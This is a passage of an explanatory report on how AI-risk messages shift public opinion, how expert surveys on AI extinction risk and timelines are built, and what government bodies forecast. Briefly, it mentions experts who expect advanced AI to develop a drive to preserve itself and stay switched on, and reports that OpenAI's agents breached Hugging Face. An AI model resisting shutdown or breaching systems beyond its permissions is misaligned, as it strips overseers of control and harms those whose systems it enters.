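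Even people's stated willingness to sign is doubtful evidence that they will act. About 43% of participants said they would sign, but about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether the warning affected the few who signed. Trippenbach and colleagues report something similar from their focus groups, where people cared a lot about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom thought of politics.

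### The Harvard book talk and other studies without a control group

A longer, livelier message might change beliefs more than a paragraph on a screen. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions after that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how people answered the same questions before and after the event.

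Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was the smallest increase possible, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80% and the reported figures are the midpoints. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

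Newcomers changed their minds the most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject.) The result in the last row comes from two people who lowered their estimates. The pattern in the other rows is plausible, because someone who has already heard an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the talk. People who were impressed by the talk may have decided that they had known little before it, and that alone could produce part of the pattern.

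The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and its median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question. The talk might not change the minds of people who would never have come. The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard Soares, an author of both the book and the study, make his case and felt they were expected to give a higher number the second time. If the organisers had assigned seats by lottery and also surveyed the people who missed out, they could have separated the effect of the talk from the effect of answering twice.

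In the informal poll *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, asked people to estimate the same danger, showed them one of several short arguments and asked again. In the main round 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. One argument was a decoy, which claimed that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It did worse than most at raising estimates, but people found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. Some of the apparent persuasion in such studies therefore comes from people not giving the same answer twice. That can't fully explain the Harvard result, where 29 people moved up and 6 moved down, but social pressure is still a possible cause.

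The same weakness affects *AI x risk in the news*, an early study by Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of the danger. In April 2023, 350 Americans read or watched news pieces about extinction, with 50 people for each piece. Their average estimates of the risk rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the piece. People were more likely to become aware of the danger when the piece came from an outlet they trusted, such as *The Economist*, than from Fox News. Each outlet's piece was different, so the gap may come from the arguments or the speakers rather than from trust.

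### Near dates, expert opinion and corrections

Insiders' warnings often give a date. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether nearer dates worry people more, in an experiment with 2,440 US adults. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers, from software engineers to nurses, by a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing work. The researchers suggest that a distant date may have seemed more believable.

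The university's article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. But according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines did not generally increase concern, although the three forecasts taken together did. None of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. A near date may help a post spread without making its readers more worried. However, the experiment was about jobs, and a date for extinction could affect people differently. People in 2024 had also seen much weaker AI than people have now, so they may have had better reason to dismiss a forecast of 2026.

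AI experts seem no easier to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave AI researchers and engineers one of four readings, including a calm explanation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and an ordinary technology article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews. That may be right, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. By the formula above, a study that small could easily miss an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

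The gateway belief model, a popular theory about climate change opinion, holds that people adjust their own views once they learn that scientists agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* applied the idea to AI in two preregistered experiments. Messages about a scientific consensus on AI's benefits raised support for AI research indirectly, by making people think that experts agreed and then making them more hopeful.

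There is no such expert consensus on extinction, and an honest summary of expert opinion may reassure people. In AI Impacts' poll, the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk. It told them that experts gave extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)", but before reading any arguments, participants had given a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%. A reader of the poll pointed out that hearing 5% gives people who start that high a reason to lower their estimates. This is a good explanation of why the argument backfired, though the poll was too rough to confirm it.

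Counterarguments had an even bigger effect. In AI Impacts' first round, each argument for danger came with objections listed underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the objections, estimates rose on average. The sample was only forty people, but the result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that show only one side, since Shumer's and Coxon's readers could find the rebuttals within hours.

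Corrections can also reduce alarm about work. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave randomly chosen people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about the likely effects of automation on the labour market. This made them less concerned, although the effect depended on their prior beliefs. The first version of the paper dates from July 2022, so the findings they saw were about earlier technology and may be less accurate today. People can also read too much into a company's demonstrations. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026), an experiment with nationally representative samples in six countries, found that videos without explicit disclosures distort what the public thinks robots can do.

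### How long the effects last

Most of these studies ended within minutes of the message. The exception is Battiston and colleagues, who went back to 2,991 of their participants about two months later. They found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any particular policy, including between people who had read the pessimistic statement and people who had read nothing.

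That is good evidence that the original 6.7-point effect did not fully last. But with roughly 700 to 870 people in each of two groups, the margin of error would be nearly 5 points, so a lasting effect of 2 or 3 points could have gone undetected. Only about a quarter of the original participants answered the second survey, and they may have been more interested in AI than the rest.

Battiston and colleagues suspect that their statements worked by priming, or bringing to mind something people already half believed. They cite earlier research in which the effects of priming faded faster than those of new information. If so, an hour with a well-argued book might have a more lasting effect than a politician's three paragraphs. Kestin and Soares could have tested this by surveying their audience again in the summer.

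### Where the results agree, and what remains untested

The controlled experiments agree most closely on the size of the effect. A single message shifts beliefs slightly, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale or a few percentage points in the demand for government action. It shifts people's willingness to act less, or not at all. These results are consistent with the small or absent shift in national polls after September 2026.

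Several studies also found the biggest changes among people whose existing views left the most room for change. At Harvard, these were the newcomers. In Battiston's experiment, the optimistic statement reassured mainly pessimists, and the gloomier ones raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Another warning probably has little effect on a reader who already shares the writer's fears.

None of these experiments compares a first-person account with an official report of the same facts. The closest is a study whose data Zhang (2026) published in *Data for*. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources: scientists, government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or AI itself. None of these sources was a worried insider. With about 106 people per source, the margin of error on a five-point scale would be around 0.3 points, too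 wide to detect most effects of the size other experiments have found.

Researchers could fill this gap by writing up one established finding, such as METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work, both as a departing engineer's story and as a page from a government report. They could survey randomly chosen readers of each version immediately and again a month later. The survey should measure knowledge as well as worry, because nearly all the studies so far measured whether people became more or less alarmed, and hardly any measured whether they became better informed. A third group could read that experts disagree, and a fourth could read the warning several times over a few weeks, as most people did in September.

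## What surveys of AI experts say

Both alarming and reassuring accounts of AI cite expert opinion, usually as a single figure such as a 5% chance of extinction. That figure depends on whom the researchers asked, how they worded the question and how they combined many different answers.

### From thousands of answers to one date

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, counted as an expert anyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. In October 2023 they emailed 18,459 such people and offered $50 for completing the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that it would not mainly attract people worried about the dangers. Of those emailed, 2,778 (15%) responded.

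For questions about dates, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

where Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to an event happening by year t, and n is the number of people. The headline date is the year when F reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

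Averaging can also produce a figure that nobody gave. If one researcher in ten were certain that something would happen by 2027 and the other nine ruled it out, the average would be 10%. The survey's 10% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2027 could therefore come from a confident minority.

The form of the question matters even more. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for the years, and their answers put a 50% chance of such machines 17 years away. The other half were given years and asked for the probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and arrived at a 50% chance by 2047.

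### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey asked about full automation in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions refer to what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. An occupation is largely made up of tasks, so the forecast dates for the two should be close together.

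| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The researchers could not explain the gap of about 70 years between the two forecasts. A gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that machines would take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Each respondent was randomly given one of the two questions, so the dates 2047 and 2116, which a reader might see in different articles, do not come from two opposing schools of experts.

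The journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, adds a third estimate. Respondents said how far their field had come towards human level since they joined it, and extrapolating that progress gave a median of 19 more years, or about 2042. The paper also shows that experts do not always bring their dates forward. Respondents to the later surveys put 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey further away than the 2016 respondents had.

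### What the 5% measured

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also answered a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence.

| What respondents put a probability on | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
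| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The first two medians are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median was twice as high. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. No respondent saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves, but the difference shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers.

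Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Half of the answers to the first question were 5% or lower, but the mean was 16.2%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

"Extinction" is a loose summary of the question, which also covered a permanent loss of human power. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

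### How the figure travelled

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* correctly reported that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, but its headline dismissed the result. The magazine cited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, who had read the questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to take an "AI-doomer" perspective.

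*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, conducted in summer 2024 according to the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In response to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) dropped the word "most", which changes the meaning because researchers can worry about existential risk without it being their greatest worry.

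The 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so both can be true of the same researchers. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry most about fake news. In Grace's survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that misinformation also topped researchers' concerns in a later survey, at 77%. An open question is a good way to learn what researchers worry about from day to day, but a poor way to learn how likely they think a disaster is.

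Researchers misreport the figures too. Field summarises the earlier surveys by writing that "10% answered 2026", which seems to mistake an average probability of 10% for the share of respondents who gave that answer. Kestin and Soares compare their Harvard audience's 50% with the 5%, but they had added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded, which they list as one possible reason for the difference.

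The most important omission now is the date of the 5% figure, which respondents gave in October 2023. AI has become far more capable since then. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but Grace still described its results as "coming soon" when the 2023 paper appeared in the journal a year later.

### The newest forecasts

The most current expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Every month it surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

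In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

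| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures measure a different outcome from the 5%. A takeover without mass deaths would count only in Grace's questions, and a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count only here. The table also shows that experts think the danger depends heavily on the speed of progress. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

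To get one overall figure, a reader would also need to know how likely experts think rapid progress is, and the panel's first results on this were misleading. The institute originally reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert could expect 23% of a divided panel to choose it while being sure that it would not be the closest match. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises the same question for offering only three scenarios, which left no separate answer for people who expected less progress than in the slow one.

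The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the panel defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expected this agreement by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median expert thought the assumption was 80% likely to hold, which lowers the chance of agreement by 2050 to about 40% and moves the date with even odds to the late 2050s.

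Panel members also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts, and finds that they expect less than the heads of AI companies warn of. So even with a median of 2050, a sizeable group may still expect AGI soon. Over nine months, experts' average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for "the technology of the century", such as electricity. But both the risk and the AGI surveys closed before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July.

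### Why experts disagree

Field found two clusters of beliefs among 111 experts. People in one cluster saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, thought humans could always switch it off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters overlap. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% called those risks overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

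The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that advocates should explain the concepts first. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

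### Where experts and the public differ

People who build or study AI are more hopeful about it than the general public. In 2024 Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and more than 1,000 US researchers who had published on AI. The researchers were considerably more optimistic, particularly about medical care, the economy and education, according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026). The paper itself compares 76 academics and industry professionals with 212 members of the public.

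| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the United States over 20 years will be positive (Forecasting Research Institute) | 57.5% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems (Forecasting Research Institute) | 72.7% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (Forecasting Research Institute) | 68.4% | 66.7% |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion (Forecasting Research Institute) | 62% | 35% |
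| AI's effect on society is negative now (Loakman and Lin) | 46% | 83% |
| AI's effect on society will be negative in future (Loakman and Lin) | 51% | 77% |

The fourth row shows that experts were much more likely than the public to expect a serious AI disaster, contrary to the usual story of calm experts and a frightened public. They also expected more good from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a later survey of the same panel, experts forecast a ten-year gain in life expectancy if AI progress is rapid.

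Loakman and Lin's figures are much less reliable for estimating the share of each group that holds a view than for comparing groups. They collected the answers in 2025, mostly from Europeans, through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. In this year's random-sample polls of Americans, the unfavourable share ranged from 39% to 57%, far below the 83% in their survey. Their experts also look unusual, since nearly half thought AI was bad for society, whereas only 9% of the researchers in Tech Brew's report thought its risks outnumbered its benefits.

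Experts can also misjudge the public. In Grace's survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity.

### Are the answers worth anything?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to predict it. They cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave odds of extinction from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. The surveyed researchers' 5% may therefore just mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%. This reply is persuasive, and LEAP's 0.08% shows that experts will give tiny numbers when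 they mean them.

LEAP also surveyed superforecasters, who do have forecasting skill. They put AGI at 2047, compared with the experts' 2050, and the chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in an earlier tournament were about equally accurate on near-term questions. Replacing researchers with skilled forecasters would therefore change these AI figures little, though both groups could still be wrong about events decades away. Grace's more modest defence is that the survey disproves the claim that nobody in the field is worried, even if its forecasts are inaccurate.

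Self-selection is harder to dismiss, because 85% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey did not answer, and worried people may have been keener to respond. However, only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Based on AI Impacts' figures, removing them would leave the median at 5% even if they had all given the highest answers. Respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not create the result, but weaker evidence about the views of people who never replied, some of whom, like Dietterich, stayed away because they disliked the questions. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents had less influential publication records than non-respondents and were more often academics. AI Impacts suggests paying some people far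 more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently, but it has not done so.

The rival survey had an even lower response rate. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which implies about 100,000 invitations for some 4,000 answers. AI Impacts has an interest in that comparison, but a larger sample doesn't fix a low response rate.

Money could also bias the answers. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of AI practitioners, whose careers may depend on the issue, thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with only 4% of the public. In the 2023 survey, however, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia, so a company salary seems to make little difference to that estimate.

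The survey's funder, Open Philanthropy, also supported work on AI safety. Grace replies that such funding was easy to get, so the team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a reasonable defence of how the team collected the answers, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the choice of questions.

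## What governments and international bodies forecast

In 2026 the public could read several accounts of where AI is heading from governments and international bodies: an international review of the research, results from the UK government's tests of AI models, scenarios for 2030 from the OECD and from Britain, and ten-year projections of the US economy and job market. The economic projections contain specific numbers, while the documents about what AI will be able to do mostly describe a range of possible futures.

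### A review of the research

The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026 and synthesises existing evidence. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content.

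The press release that PR Newswire (2026) distributed is confident about recent progress, but progress to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary from a project for civil society groups. CADE also notes that tests companies run before releasing a system do not always predict how it behaves in use, and that developers keep key information to themselves. Both weaknesses also affect a review of published research, which could not, for example, have covered the unreleased models that METR learned about at Anthropic.

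In a 2025 opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), the lead writers admitted that a yearly review is too slow. That year they also began to issue shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), is dated 25 November 2025 and covers technical safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition seems to have had no such update by early December.

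### Tests by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading AI models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the first public analysis of the results. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, dated 18 December 2025, lists the fields covered as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models and had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

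The institute tests models itself, so it does not have to wait for other people's research, and it has no product to sell. Its report describes what models can do now and how that has changed, so anyone who wants a forecast has to extend the trend themselves. The main uncertainty, as in CADE's summary, is whether test results carry over to real use.

According to the factsheet, the government wanted to "cut through hype and misinformation". Even so, the institute describes the pace of progress in terms about as strong as any in Shumer's essay.

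### Scenarios to 2030

Scenario writers describe several futures that seem possible, so that officials can ask whether a policy would still make sense in each one. They don't try to predict what will happen.

The OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), on the same day that the International AI Safety Report came out. The paper sets out four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. It draws on experts' views and a trial version of the OECD's indicators of AI capability, according to *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, an OECD web page that also introduces the paper. Pathak (2026) reports in *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030* that the experts had little confidence in their ability to predict.

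The UK's Government Office for Science updated its AI scenarios in 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes a range from slower progress, with less disruption than expected, to a take-off with large economic effects. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* states that the scenarios "are not predictions", but the next sentence predicts that AI "will have a profound impact by 2030", a claim too vague to test.

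The International AI Safety Report, the OECD paper and the British scenarios all allow for anything from a slowdown to an acceleration. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the range is right than it looks, because they are not independent of one another. The International AI Safety Report drew on the OECD's scenarios, and the OECD nominated a member of the report's panel. The AI Security Institute helped with the British scenarios.

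### Growth: the Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of laws for the US Congress, needs one figure for each year of a budget projection, so it can't offer a set of possible futures. In December 2024 it said in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* that the direction, size and timing of AI's effects on the budget were uncertain. By February 2026 it had made a numerical estimate of AI's contribution to growth.

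CBO (2025) explains the method in a slide presentation. The staff first estimate potential output, the most that the economy can sustain, with a growth model. The textbook form of such a model is

g_Y = g_A + a·g_K + (1 − a)·g_L,

where g_Y is the growth of output, g_K the growth of capital (such as buildings, machines and software), g_L the growth of the workforce, and a the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The remaining term, g_A, is the growth of total factor productivity, meaning output that extra workers and capital do not explain. A second, statistical model then estimates how far actual output will differ from potential output.

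AI affects the projection mainly through g_A. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year for AI over the coming decade. They calculate that an extra 0.5 points a year would raise GDP by about 5% after ten years, so 0.1 points should raise it by about 1%. *Fortune* reported a matching gain by 2036 in Bove's *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (2026).

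CBO (2026) does not project a wave of job losses. It expects unemployment of 4.6% in 2026 and 4.2% by 2032. The second figure is its "noncyclical" rate, the level to which unemployment returns in its model after booms and slumps. Permanent job losses from AI would appear in the projection only if CBO staff raised that rate themselves. Dynan and colleagues tried something like this. In the harshest of their four scenarios, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than CBO expects, unemployment gradually rises by two points, and the share of adults in the labour force falls by four. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, a task they considered "exceedingly difficult".

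CBO is more precise about its own uncertainty than any of the scenario writers. CBO (2026) aims for "the middle of the range of likely outcomes" and calls the projections highly uncertain. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%. There is also a two-thirds chance that GDP, including inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7% to 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The middle of that range is 3.9%, so even the extra point of growth in the harshest scenario would leave the average inside the range if inflation were as CBO expects. CBO's small figure for AI is therefore a best guess about the middle and doesn't rule out a boom.

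Outside assessments of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News he would "put in a bigger boost" than CBO does, but didn't think anybody could know. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the apparent technology boom in US productivity disappears after adjustments for the business cycle. Output grew by about 5% a year during the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, and CSIS sees nothing similar in the current data. The White House, by contrast, expects "a new wave of profound economic transformation" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), an official paper that also promotes policy, published a few weeks before CBO's outlook.

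### Jobs: the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead and updates the figures annually. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster by BLS staff, explains that the projections are based on historical trends. AI is too new to have had much effect on those trends, so the staff did extra research on the occupations and industries it is most likely to affect and adjusted the projections where they thought the evidence justified it.

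*Employment Projections* (2026), which BLS released on 27 August, projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million jobs, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. The slowdown is probably due more to an ageing population and lower immigration than to AI; CBO also expects the first two to hold back the labour force. BLS expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3%, about twice the average, and office and administrative support jobs to fall by 4.0%, or 752,100, partly because of automation, including AI.

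BLS states the loss to the nearest hundred jobs, but in the same release it advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes, not the exact values. It also says it adjusts for new technology "conservatively", for instance when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. Its projections reflect this caution. After a year of fast progress in AI, the projected fall in office jobs had hardly changed from the previous round's 3.9%, and the projected fall in sales jobs had shrunk from 2.0% to 1.4%.

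The case for caution is that AI's effects so far are small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, describes the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed. But Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette, in *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), that what has happened so far has "very little predictive power" for the job market in five, ten or fifteen years. If he is right, a method that waits for convincing evidence will not detect any sudden change until it has begun.

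BLS also introduced a table that ranks 831 occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do or assist with their tasks. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how the staff built it:

1. They took five existing measures from outside researchers. Three estimate what AI could do in each occupation, and two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.
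2. They converted each score into a percentile rank, so that a score of 0.8 means that 80% of occupations scored lower.
3. They filled in the 211 missing scores out of 4,155 with predictions from the other data.
4. They took the median rank of the three theoretical measures and the median rank of the two usage measures.
5. An algorithm sorted the occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure.

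BLS stresses that a category is not a forecast of job losses. The ranks are relative, so every occupation could become twice as exposed without changing category. Three of the five measures also depend on a single team's view of what a language model can do, because one of the three theoretical measures applies the framework of another and Anthropic's measure uses the same task ratings.

### How people hear about them

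There seem to be no public figures for how many people read these documents, so nobody can compare their readership directly with the 170 million views of Coxon's thread. The German technology site Heise covered the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety Report 2026*, under a headline about inadequate safety practices. An Australian news agency carried the press release, and Australia's Department of Industry summarised the findings in *International AI safety report 2026*, noting that the report makes no policy recommendations. Global Government Forum, which covered the British scenarios, writes for civil servants.

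The general press covered CBO's outlook, but as news about other subjects. The outlook came out on 11 February 2026, the same day that *Fortune* republished Shumer's essay. *Fortune* also covered it that day, in an article by Bove with a headline about immigration. Bove wrote that AI could help make up for missing workers, with a gain that might be worth several hundred billion dollars. Lawder and Cowan (2026) led their Reuters report with the budget deficit and described the AI boost as "nominal", about a tenth of a point a year. Both articles are accurate, but someone who read Bove's would probably think CBO expected AI to matter a good deal, while someone who read the Reuters report would probably think it expected almost no effect.

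The low profile is partly deliberate. The British government wants departments to use its scenarios as a common starting point for planning, and Bengio's team writes for policymakers. BLS projections do reach the public through the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a career guide covering about four in five US jobs. A student who looks up accounting there is using an official projection, perhaps without knowing it. Most other people probably won't come across these documents, since a long technical report is unlikely to spread on social media.

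### Lag, hedging and accountability

The usual complaint about official documents is that they are out of date when they appear and too cautious to be useful.

| Source | Published | Evidence runs to | On capability or jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | December 2025 | About November 2025 | "an extraordinary pace of development" |
| PR Newswire, for the International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | 2025 | AI has "continued to improve rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding, and autonomous operation" |
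| CBO, economic outlook | February 2026 | 3 December 2025 | "faster productivity growth as generative artificial intelligence (AI) is more widely adopted" |
| BLS, job projections | August 2026 | 2025 | AI "may limit demand for some jobs" in the arts, media and sports |
| BLS, exposure categories | August 2026 | Mid-2023 for theory, 2025 for use | "any potential employment impacts stemming from AI are highly uncertain" |

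CBO's ten-week delay does little harm, because growth and unemployment usually change slowly. In AI, the time horizon grows by about half in ten weeks at METR's latest doubling time. Delay matters most for the exposure table, because the time horizon of the best models has grown roughly 600-fold since GPT-4 in 2023. The ranking wouldn't be affected if AI had improved equally at everything, but most of the five measures leave out AI that makes images and video, so they may rank illustrators, for instance, too low.

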